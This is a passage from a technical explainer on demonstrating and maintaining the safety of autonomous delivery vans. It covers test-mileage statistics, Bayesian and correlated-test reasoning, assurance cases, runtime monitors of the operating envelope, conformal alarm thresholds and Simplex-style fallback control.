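The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans a 22-day test, sees one crash and then extends it to 35 days gives the vans two chances to pass, so a fleet exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the builder changes the software after the crash, the count strictly starts again, unless there are good grounds for counting the old miles toward the new version.

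Proving that the vans are somewhat better than people takes far longer than showing that they meet a fixed limit. Kalra and Paddock use the formula

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{z_C + z_P}{\lambda_h - \lambda}\right)^2$$

where $\lambda_h$ is the human rate and $\lambda$ is the vehicles' true rate. The value of $z_C$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and $z_P$ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so a small improvement needs an enormous test. Vehicles that kill 20% fewer people than human drivers would need 11 billion miles, or 227 years of the fleet's driving. For a 5% improvement the figure is 215 billion miles. Injuries are common enough to make the comparison practical, since a 20% improvement there needs 161 million miles, a little over three years.

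These comparative figures use a normal (bell-curve) approximation, which Kalra and Paddock recommend only when more than 30 failures are expected. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that the approximation is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes and proposes a method for between zero and ten deaths. The formula with $k$ above is already exact for small counts if the rate is constant and the miles are independent.

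### The 1993 arguments

Aviation engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem long before driverless cars reached public roads. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight-control program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The program would have to run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

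Software has a failure rate even though it does not wear out. Butler and Finelli explain that its faults are present from the start, and a program fails when an input happens to reach one of them. The failures are random because inputs arrive unpredictably.

Engineers often reach very low failure rates in hardware by installing several components that can each do the job. If two independent components each fail once in 100,000 flights, both should fail on the same flight only once in 10 billion flights. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can assume separately written versions of a program fail independently, because their programmers may make the same mistakes in the same difficult places. Confirming that the versions fail independently at such low rates would require another impossibly long test.

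Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian reasoning, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. Someone who begins with no view about the failure rate and then sees 1,000 hours without a failure can justify only about an even chance of another 1,000 hours without one. On that reasoning, even a failure-free test can't support a claim about a period much longer than the test.

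Butler and Finelli call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours. Human drivers have a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which at an average of 25 mph is about 2.7 per 10 million hours. That is just outside the ultrareliable range, so the fleet can test the limit in years rather than millennia. A company that wants to show its vehicles are 100 times safer than human drivers must demonstrate a rate well inside the range, where Butler and Finelli's 1993 arguments apply in full.

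These arguments concern testing alone. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) reply that assessors usually know more about a system than its test record. A vehicle's driving may depend on machine-learned software that nobody can fully verify, but a separate and much simpler subsystem may be able to stop the vehicle. Engineers can check that subsystem with conventional methods, and the results should count towards the assessment of the vehicle.

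### Conservative Bayesian inference

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing starts. Few assessors have enough evidence to specify one. If they choose a convenient curve, its shape adds unjustified assumptions, which can determine the answer when the data contain few or no failures. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then use the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. Zhao and colleagues apply this method to the human death rate.

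1. Set the limit, $p$, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.
2. State what the other evidence supports. In the example, the assessors are 90% confident that the vehicle is at least 100 times safer than the limit, which gives an engineering goal, $\epsilon$, of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles.
3. Place the remaining 10% where it does the most damage. This is just above the limit, because a vehicle there is unacceptable but is more likely than any worse vehicle to get through the test without a death.
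4. Place the 90% exactly at the engineering goal, the worst rate that the assessors' belief allows.
5. Multiply each share by its chance of surviving $n$ miles without a death, and work out how much of the total belongs to the acceptable vehicle:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{0.9\,e^{-\epsilon n}}{0.9\,e^{-\epsilon n} + 0.1\,e^{-pn}}$$

After 69 million miles, the acceptable vehicle contributes 0.893 and the unacceptable one 0.047, so the confidence is $0.893/0.940$, or 95%. The vans would need about 17 months to drive that far, instead of the 5.5 years required under the earlier formula. But assessors who start with only 10% confidence in the engineering goal need 476 million miles, or nine and a half years.

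The saving comes almost entirely from the initial belief. A vehicle just over the limit has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without killing anyone, so passing is weak evidence on its own. Most of the final 95% confidence was there before the test began. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial figure on the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and later proved safe. This is reasonable for simple shutdown systems with decades of records. Driverless vans have little such history, and starting with 90% confidence that a new vehicle is 100 times safer than a human driver would be bold.

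If the assessors state a belief about one engineering goal and nothing stricter, the method cannot justify a claim better than that goal, however much failure-free driving there is.

A single death can also reverse the advantage. For a limit of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a flat prior needs 1.15 billion miles after one death, while the conservative method needs 3.88 billion, even with 90% initial confidence. After a death, the conservative method's worst case is that a good vehicle would be almost perfect, which makes the death strong evidence of a bad one. The requirement therefore depends on the lowest death rate the assessors think possible. Zhao and colleagues set it at one per $10^{15}$ miles, but raising it to one per $10^{12}$ would cut the requirement to about 2.2 billion miles.

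### When passing more tests lowers confidence

All these calculations assume that each mile or test is independent of the last. Salako and Zhao drop that assumption. In their model, $x$ is the overall chance that a test fails and $\lambda$, redefined here, is the chance that a test fails if the previous one failed. The tests are independent when $\lambda$ equals $x$, and successes and failures come in runs when $\lambda$ is larger.

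In the extreme case, every test in a series has the same result as the first. A system that fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 demands then has a chance of just under 0.9999 of passing the whole series, however many tests it contains. This can happen if the tests are all easy in the same way, or if the test oracle (the program or person that judges each result) overlooks failures.

In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the limit is one failure per 10,000 demands, and the assessors start out 75% confident that the system fails no more than once in 100,000. Suppose, for illustration, that they assign the other 25% to the system being just over the limit, with 20% for independent tests and 5% for perfectly correlated ones.

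| Tests passed without a failure | Confidence if all tests are independent | Confidence with the 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | 43% |

Confidence rises at first because the early successes rule out an ordinary unreliable system. But a good system that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail about three times in 300,000. If it doesn't fail at all in that many, a fault in the tests becomes the likelier explanation.

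Confidence declines only because the assessors refuse to assume that the system might be better than one failure in 100,000. If they have evidence that it may contain no faults, as they might for a very simple shutdown program, they would expect a perfect record, so seeing one does not lower their confidence. A few scattered failures can also help, because they prove that the tests are not all bound to pass.

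Even slight doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the reliability claim they support. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which 100,000 failure-free tests support a failure rate of at most 4.7 per 100,000, at 99% confidence, if the tests are independent. With a 0.35% prior belief that the tests are positively correlated, they support a rate of at most one in ten, about 2,000 times worse.

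The vans' 22-day test has this weakness. A thousand vans running the same software through the same three dry weeks of July can drive 3 million miles without a single sensor cover filming over on a wet road. The formula counts those miles as 3 million separate pieces of evidence, but none of them is evidence about the winter fault. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (Thomas, 2016), from a mailing-list discussion of the RAND report, makes the general point that the miles count only if the vehicles drive them under the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers in the comparison. For the vans, that means spreading the test over a year, or at least over the depots and seasons that differ most.

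### Simulation, accelerated testing and growth curves

Simulation can cover far more miles than any road test. Zhao and colleagues note that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and over 10 billion in simulation. If a simulated mile were as good evidence as a real one, 10 billion miles without a death would support a claim that the system's death rate is about 36 times lower than that of human drivers.

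Estimating a failure rate by simulation requires a simulator that includes everything that could cause a death, as often as it occurs on the road. A simulator whose sensors are always clean will never produce a winter collision caused by dirty ones, even in 10 billion miles. The same omission affects every mile, so the results are correlated in the way Salako and Zhao describe, and running more miles does not remove the doubt. Simulation is much better at finding faults than at proving their absence, because engineers can confirm a simulated crash on a test track. Before using it to estimate a failure rate, they would have to run matched trials in the simulator and on the road, and show that the results agree in the conditions that matter, including the bad ones.

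Accelerated testing shortens real trials by skipping the uneventful time between demands. If a van needs to brake once every 1,000 miles for someone stepping into the road, the fleet would have to drive 3 million miles to collect 3,000 cases. Testers using a moving dummy on a track could run one case every five minutes and finish in 250 hours. If there were no failures in the 3,000 cases, the results would support a failure rate of at most one per 1,000 demands, at 95% confidence.

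Butler and Finelli give a formula for how much this can help. If a system must have no more than a probability $P$ of failing during a mission of length $t$, receives $K$ inputs per unit of time, and takes time $R$ to test on each input, the expected time to the first failure for a system that only just meets the requirement is

$$D = \frac{RKt}{P}$$

For a ten-hour mission, with $P$ at one in a billion and each test taking a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. One that receives a single input a day needs 1.3 years. Accelerated testing therefore suits systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly, such as a reactor shutdown system. It does little for programs that are constantly busy, such as those for flight control and driving.

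Testing this way also assumes that the system behaves the same when demands arrive close together, that the oracle can judge results as fast as they arrive, and that the selected cases resemble those in service. If a dummy always enters from the left at walking pace, for example, 3,000 tests could give nearly identical results.

Engineers can also use reliability growth curves. They test a program until it fails, fix the fault, and repeat, then plot how the failure rate falls with each repair and extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.107 after the second and 0.00077 after the sixth, and the logarithms of the figures fit a straight line reasonably well.

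The target for a flight program that receives ten inputs a second is 2.78 failures per $10^{15}$ inputs. According to the fitted line, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet it, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Butler and Finelli then assumed a much easier case, with one input a minute and tests that run 1,000 times faster than real use. The last fault would still take 42 years to appear, and the figure ranges from 19 to 66 years across the six programs.

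The extrapolation also assumes that every repair works, that repairs introduce no new faults, and that the remaining faults follow the same pattern as the ones already found. There is no particular reason to expect the same pattern, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first and may leave a single rare and serious one.

Disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over, are an obvious measure for developers of driverless vehicles to plot on such a curve. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend useful for planning but reject it as the direct basis of a safety claim. The rate can fall because the software has improved, but also because the company has moved to easier roads or its safety drivers have become more willing to wait before taking over. Even a real improvement in common, minor errors may not extend to the rare ones that kill people.

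### The assurance case

None of these methods is enough alone, so someone has to combine their results. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It starts with one overall claim and divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. It also records the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim, so that a reviewer can challenge them.

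Part of a case for the vans might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption a reviewer should question |
|---|---|---|
| The vans cause no more than one injury crash per million miles | 3 million failure-free miles | The test included winter conditions |
| Emergency braking works in at least 999 cases out of 1,000 | 3,000 track trials and verification of the braking software | The trials included filmed sensor covers |
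| The sensor covers stay clean | Depot washing records | The night shift remains fully staffed |
| The vans handle closed roads correctly | Simulation and 3,000 real encounters | The encounters included police officers and temporary signs |

Setting out the case this way shows a dependence between claims that separate test reports would not show. If the trials used clean covers, the first two claims both depend on the third. When the night shift lost half its staff, three of the four claims would have lost their support at once.

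Doubts about individual claims also add up when the claims are combined. If the overall claim requires five smaller claims to be true, and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. A case with a hundred well-supported claims can therefore leave considerable room for error. Two kinds of evidence for the same claim can reduce the doubt, but only to the extent that they would not both be wrong for the same reason.

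An assurance case cannot supply evidence that nobody has collected. If nobody writing it thought of salt on the sensor covers, it will contain no claim about salt, and a reviewer who checks only what is written will not notice the omission. Good argument also cannot shorten the test for deaths. Three million miles without a death support only the claim that the vans kill no more than one person per million miles, which is about 92 times the human rate. Any claim that their rate is closer to the human one has to rest on other evidence, such as the verification of the braking system, or remain unproven at launch.

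Kalra and Paddock expect some of that uncertainty to persist whatever methods developers use, and recommend pilot studies before widespread use. A pilot limits the harm if the vans turn out to be unsafe. At the worst death rate that a 3-million-mile test allows, 1,000 vans could kill 50 people a year, while 20 vans driving a total of a million miles a year could kill one. But those 20 vans would take 275 years to complete the failure-free test for deaths. The operator therefore has to enlarge the fleet before the proof is complete, and should state in the assurance case how much of the claim still depends on performance in service.

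## Detecting that the system is leaving its envelope

Test results support using the vans only inside the declared envelope, so something has to detect when a van in service is leaving it. A runtime monitor is a component that checks during operation whether the system is still inside its envelope or behaving safely. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that monitors can handle systems far too complex to prove safe in advance, but give weaker guarantees than a proof would.

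Careful route planning can't remove the need for a monitor. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which examines driverless lorries running between depots, treats some exits from the envelope as inevitable on open roads. It divides detection into two claims that need separate evidence: the vehicle measures each attribute correctly, and it then correctly classifies the conditions as inside or outside the envelope. If a van's rain gauge is blocked, for example, the first claim fails even if the van's rule about rain is perfect.

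*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they detect: breaches of the declared conditions, inputs unlike the training data, and signs that the model is failing.

### Checks of declared attributes

The simplest monitor reads a sensor for each attribute in the envelope, compares the reading with the permitted range, and outputs "inside" or "outside", often with a warning stage between them. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for a drone that stood in for an air taxi and had to spot people on its landing pad. The person detector's envelope covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, camera tilts within 10 degrees, and a fixed area of an airfield. The drone's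 satellite receiver does not measure height above the ground, so the monitor calculates it by subtracting the terrain's elevation, taken from a map, from the receiver's altitude reading. An error in the map would therefore make the calculated height wrong.

A monitor can also recalculate a limit as conditions change. *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for setting a speed limit in rain. The monitor uses the intensity of the rain to calculate the depth of water on the road, then the tyres' grip and the stopping distance. Rain also shortens the range of the vehicle's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The monitor finds the speed at which the stopping distance equals that range, and lowers that speed further if the tyres might start to float on the water. The same reasoning produced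 the 27 mph limit for a van with a filmed sensor cover on a wet road. Yu and colleagues tested their method only in simulation.

Engineers can read and verify rules like these, which is a large advantage over anything learned from data. The rules typically fail when nobody thought to list a condition, or when a sensor gives a wrong but plausible reading.

A smaller problem is that a vehicle can repeatedly enter and leave its envelope when conditions hover around a limit. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* gives 250 milliseconds as an example of a limit on data connection delay. The usual remedy for repeated crossings is hysteresis, which means using a stricter limit for returning than for leaving. A van that stops normal driving at 250 milliseconds might resume it only after the delay has stayed below 200 milliseconds for half a minute.

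### Inputs unlike the training data

A machine-learned model tends to do well on inputs that resemble its training data and less well on others. An out-of-distribution detector takes the same input as the model, such as a camera image, and scores how much it differs from the training data. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops relying on the model's output.

Torens and colleagues measured four properties of each image: its brightness, its colour saturation, its entropy (how widely the shades of grey vary) and the number of edges in it. They recorded the range of each property over the training images and flagged new images at the extremes. Checking one property at a time misses odd combinations, because a dark image with many sharp edges could be unusual even if its darkness and its edges are each ordinary. They therefore also used the Mahalanobis distance:

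$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of properties of the new image, $\mu$ is their average over the training images, and $\Sigma$ records how much each property varies and which ones vary together.

The researchers flew the drone 12 times, with mannequins on the ground for all but the first flight, and recorded 6,993 images. On the last flight they stuck three layers of clear tape over the lens, which blurs an image much as salt film would. They conclude that monitoring the envelope can support both performance and safety, but warn that the threshold is a compromise. A strict threshold keeps only images on which the person detector does well, but it leaves long gaps in which the drone has no usable detection.

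Out-of-distribution detection can find gaps inside the declared envelope. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. Chinese signs are outside its declared envelope, but it may also have seen too few examples of a rare European sign to learn it. Checking declared attributes would not reveal this gap, because the European sign is inside the envelope.

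In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while the correct answer for each input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. This occurs when a model trained on daytime images is used at night, when a camera mount works loose, or when software that expects Celsius receives Fahrenheit.

These detectors typically fail by treating unfamiliarity as a sign of danger, so they reject strange images that the model would have handled and accept ordinary-looking ones that it gets wrong. If the detector is itself a neural network, someone has to justify its training set as well. Christensen and colleagues left such detectors out of their work on data-based envelopes because each would need its own envelope.

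### The system's estimate of its own success

A third kind of monitor examines the model's internal values or its answers. It might compare several predictions for the same scene, or check whether a detected pedestrian vanishes from one frame to the next. The monitor outputs a score or a probability that the task will succeed.

The right response to a low confidence estimate depends on its cause. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot reduce, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. A van cannot predict with certainty whether a pedestrian waiting at the kerb will step out, so it should slow down. If its confidence is low because it has never encountered a horse-drawn cart, its developer can collect examples.

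An estimated probability is calibrated if it matches the frequency of success:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the estimate. Of all the occasions on which a van gives itself a 90% chance, it should succeed on 90%. Testers measure the departure from this ideal by sorting the estimates into $B$ groups and calculating the expected calibration error:

$$ECE = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{success rate}_b - \text{average estimate}_b\,\right|$$

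where group $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ estimates. Suppose a van gives itself a 99% chance on 9,000 deliveries and succeeds on 97% of them, then gives itself 80% on another 1,000 and succeeds on 85%. The error is $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 5$, or 2.3 percentage points.

A confidence estimate can have a low calibration error and still be useless as a warning. A van that succeeds on 98% of its deliveries and always reports 98% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its operators can't tell from the reports which deliveries are likely to fail.

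A system outside its envelope typically fails by making a confident mistake. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) notes that covariate shift can produce wrong predictions with high confidence. If salt film hides a pedestrian from a van's camera, the model receives an image of an empty road and may classify it as empty with high confidence. Good calibration measured with clean camera covers does not prevent this.

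### Conformal prediction

Any monitor that outputs a score needs a threshold, and conformal prediction is a way of choosing one that comes with a guarantee.

1. Collect $n$ successful runs under the intended conditions.
2. Record the highest score the monitor gives during each run, $s_1, \dots, s_n$.
3. Choose a tolerable false alarm rate $\alpha$ and set the threshold $q$ equal to the $k$-th smallest score, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
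4. Raise an alarm in a new run if its score exceeds $q$.

For a new successful run under the same conditions,

$$P(s_{n+1} > q) \le \alpha$$

The proof does not assume any particular distribution of scores. If the new run comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among them. With 99 calibration runs and $\alpha$ at 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, and the new run's score exceeds it only if it ranks in the top five of the 100. With ten runs, the smallest false alarm rate the rule can guarantee is one in 11.

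The guarantee covers only false alarms. The calibration runs contain no failures, so they cannot be used to estimate how many the monitor will miss. The bound is also an average over the calibration conditions, so a monitor can satisfy it while raising very few false alarms in dry weather and many in rain. If the mix of dry and wet days changes, the bound is no longer guaranteed. Statisticians can restore it by reweighting the calibration runs to match the new mix, provided they know how the mix has changed and conditions are otherwise the same. Reweighting does not help if a film forms on the sensor and none of the calibration runs included one.

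Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tested the approach on robots that had learned tasks by imitating people. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that such robots may choose very different actions from one moment to the next while working normally, which makes them hard to monitor. A robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, for example, so a wide spread in its proposed actions is weak evidence that it is failing. Römer, Kobras and colleagues instead used entropy to measure whether the proposed actions formed tight clusters, and combined this with a detector for unfamiliar observations.

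The robots sorted blocks, stacked blocks, pushed a T-shaped object into position, folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair. To provoke failures, the researchers changed conditions such as the size of the blocks and the starting position of the rope. They calibrated on 50 successful runs for each of the three simulated tasks and ten for each of the two real ones. They averaged the results over target false alarm rates from 1% to 10%.

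| Signs needed for an alarm | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs wrongly flagged | Time of alarm, as a share of the longest allowed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both | Conformal, changing during the run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both | Changing, without the guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The false alarm targets average 5.5%, yet the two conformal versions that needed both signs flagged 13% and 16% of successful runs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because many of the successful runs took place in altered conditions, which the guarantee excludes. Ten runs are also too few for most of the targets, and the researchers used the same runs to train the unfamiliarity detector and set its threshold, which the strict proof does not allow. Operators would be tempted to take the same shortcuts,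 so they should measure the false alarm rate in service instead of relying on the target.

### Three monitors on a runway camera

Dario and colleagues compared all three kinds of monitor on one task, finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained a detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. The first monitor checked that the aircraft's position and attitude were within a declared approach path. The second used the four image properties from the drone study. The third compared the detector's internal values with those from its correct detections in training.

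| Monitor | Images rejected | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Declared attributes | 20.5% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 19.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model's own failure signs | 10.6% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The first three columns of figures are shares of all the test images. Dividing them gives the last column, which makes the result look much weaker. Together, the monitors halved the number of wrong results that got through, but largely by rejecting two images in five. Rejecting the same number at random would have left 12.0% instead of 10.5%. The third monitor was the most selective, because it responds to trouble in the detector and not just to unusual images.

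The monitors' ranking changed on degraded images. In heavy fog, the monitor for unfamiliar inputs cut the wrong results accepted from 29.3% to 1.2%, but it did so by rejecting about 95% of all images. In heavy noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor that looked for signs of the detector's own failure still let through 76.9%. The declared-attribute monitor could not react to the degradation because the aircraft's position and attitude had not changed. Even the monitor for unfamiliar inputs did little against a medium-strength frosted blur, perhaps the nearest equivalent to salt film, reducing wrong results only from 38.6% to 32.7%.

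Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use. Their monitors were deliberately simple, and more sophisticated ones would presumably do better, but even a much better monitor has trouble when departures from the envelope are rare.

### Fifteen hundred alarms a day

Suppose each van makes one overall check per mile. The fleet drives 50 million miles a year, so it makes about 137,000 checks a day. Suppose also that a van is outside its envelope at 0.1% of these checks, which is between the exit rates assumed earlier for the narrow and wide envelopes.

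A monitor that detects 95% of departures, with false alarms on only 1% of the other checks, would be far better than any in the runway test. Each day it catches 130 of the 137 departures and misses seven. It also raises about 1,370 false alarms, so there are about 1,500 alarms in total. The share that are true is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 9\%$$

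where $\pi$ is the share of checks made outside the envelope, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false alarm rate. Checks inside the envelope outnumber the others by 999 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. Someone also has to answer any that the vans cannot resolve alone.

The operator can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the monitor will then miss more departures. The table below assumes that the monitor's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for checks inside the envelope and one for checks outside. The last column also assumes that every alarm stops the van, and that one stop in 100,000 and one missed departure in 1,000 end in a collision.

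| False alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms a day | Missed departures a day | Share of alarms that are true | Collisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 97.6% | 3,113 | 3 | 4% | 13 |
| 1% | 95% | 1,368 | 7 | 9% | 8 |
| 0.13% | 83% | 185 | 23 | 38% | 9 |
| 0.023% | 68% | 32 | 44 | 75% | 16 |

The people answering alarms would much prefer the third row, which is only slightly more dangerous than the second. The fourth has the highest share of true alarms, three in four, but twice as many collisions as the second. If stopping were riskier, the best threshold would be higher. An operator who tunes the monitor by counting complaints about false alarms will probably set the threshold too high, because nobody complains about a departure that the monitor missed.

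One check per mile is also a simplification. At an average of 25 mph, a monitor that runs ten times a second makes 1,440 checks in a mile, so a false alarm rate of 1% per check would produce about 14 false alarms. Practical monitors therefore combine scores over a short window. When Römer and colleagues used the score from a single moment, they flagged most successful runs. Combining scores helps less when the same cause affects all of them. For example, sunlight reflected from a wet road may distort every frame for several seconds, so the tenth unusual frame adds little evidence to the first.

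### Warning early enough

Waiting for more evidence also uses up time. An alarm is useful only if

$$t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{response}} < t_{\text{available}}$$

where the available time runs from the first sign of trouble to the moment when harm becomes unavoidable. The margin for rain in the vans' envelope was $m = rt + e$, which allowed for the two minutes a van needs to reach a safe stop but not for any delay in noticing the rain. If the van checks at intervals of $\Delta$, the margin becomes

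$$m = r(t + \Delta) + e$$

At 30 mph, a van that checks once per mile checks every two minutes. This raises the margin from 1.3 to 2.3 mm/h, so the van would have to respond when rain reaches 0.2 mm/h, which is barely drizzle. If it checked every ten seconds, it could wait until about 1.1 mm/h.

Abraham and colleagues recount how a test car run by Uber killed a woman who was crossing a road with a bicycle in 2018. The car's sensors detected her six seconds before the impact, and the software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It determined that emergency braking was needed only 1.3 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled automatic emergency braking in those circumstances, and the system had no means of alerting the driver. One of the delivery vans, travelling at 30 mph on a dry road, needs 19.5 metres to stop. It covers 80 metres in six seconds,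 four times the distance it needs, but only 17.4 metres in 1.3 seconds, so if it braked that late it would still hit the person at about 12 mph.

The robot experiment shows the same conflict between speed and accuracy. When either of the two signs was enough to raise an alarm, the average alarm came earlier, at 20% of the longest allowed run, but more than half of the successful runs also set one off. Römer and colleagues suggest that kind of setting where a failure could injure people. However, they measure alarm times from the start of the run, so their figures do not show how long anyone would have had to act before the robot dropped something.

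Some monitors aim to predict that a system will leave its envelope. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents a method for learning, from a sequence of observations, whether a system is about to leave its ODD. A forecast gives the vehicle time for a milder response than an emergency stop, such as slowing down or switching to a simpler backup controller. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that reduce what a vehicle attempts before its normal performance becomes unsafe. Forecasts work for rain and fading data connections, which usually develop with some warning, but are little help when there is none, as with a police officer standing around a blind corner.

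### Departures the system does not recognise

The detection rates above cover only departures that someone could label and count. A van with a rain gauge can detect that it has entered heavy rain. If a condition is missing from the list and does not disturb any score, the van keeps driving as before. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, if an error then occurs, whether the vehicle can still stop safely could depend on luck.

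Slow changes are particularly easy to miss. Hodge and colleagues contrast a lighting failure in a warehouse, which changes a robot's images at once, with growing crops, which change a farm robot's images over weeks. They recommend monitoring over several timescales. Suppose salt film shifts the average edge count of a van's images by a fifth of its normal variation. That shift is too small to detect in a single image, but over 1,000 independent images the random error in the average is only about a thirtieth of the normal variation, making the shift about six times as large as the error. Images from the same street resemble one another, so the van would need more than 1,000, but a day's driving would provide enough.

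A second source of information helps most if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. Two monitors that each miss 5% of departures would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent. If one percentage point of each monitor's misses comes from a shared cause, such as salt on two neighbouring covers, the pair misses nearly 1.2%. A second camera of the same type behind the same kind of cover is therefore a poor check on the first, and a radar or a temperature forecast is a better one.

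A map can also serve as an independent reference. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) compared the lane markings and landmarks that a vehicle detected with those on a detailed map, and combined the result with what earlier tests had shown about likely failures. The same comparison would reveal the salt film. If the map places a signpost 50 metres ahead and the van detects it only at 25, the sensor has lost half its range, whatever the image scores are. The operator could run a similar check more cheaply by putting a dummy 50 metres from the depot gate and holding back any van that fails to detect it in the morning.

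Reports from people outside the van can cover some conditions that its sensors cannot detect. Road authorities announce closures, depot staff see dirty covers, and members of the public phone about a van stuck across a tram line. These reports usually arrive too late for the first van, and some are wrong. But when one van meets a flooded underpass, a report within five minutes can keep most of the other 999 away. The operator can then add flooding to the list of attributes and install a sensor or data source that detects it.

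## Automatic fallback when the envelope is left

A fallback is what a system does by itself when it can no longer continue its task safely. The first autonomous van to reach a flooded underpass, for example, has to respond before anyone at the depot knows about the water. A fallback must begin early enough to work and lead to a safer situation than continuing would have.

### The Simplex architecture

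Runtime assurance addresses the timing. It leaves an unproven controller in charge of a machine but overrides any command that would put the machine in danger. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a common form of it, the Simplex architecture, which has these parts:

- The primary controller does the job well, but nobody can fully verify it. It may be a neural network or a human pilot.
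- The backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking in a straight line, which engineers can verify.
- The monitor tracks the machine's state and the primary controller's commands.
- The switch decides which controller's command reaches the brakes and steering.

Once engineers have verified the backup and the switch, the builder can retrain the primary controller without repeating that work. Hobbs and colleagues add that this arrangement should increase confidence in a system but does not excuse using a primary controller that nobody has any confidence in.

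The switch needs to know which states the backup can still recover from. A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph has not yet broken the rule against hitting walls, but no braking system could save it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate the allowed states, in which nothing has gone wrong yet, from the safe states, from which the backup can prevent anything from going wrong later. If $C_S$ is the set of safe states, the switching rule in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) is, in slightly simpler notation,

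$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{primary}} & \text{if } x' \in C_S \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $u$ is the command that reaches the machine and $x'$ is the predicted state one time step later if the primary controller gets its way. The rule uses the predicted state because once the machine has left $C_S$, it is too late for the backup to help.

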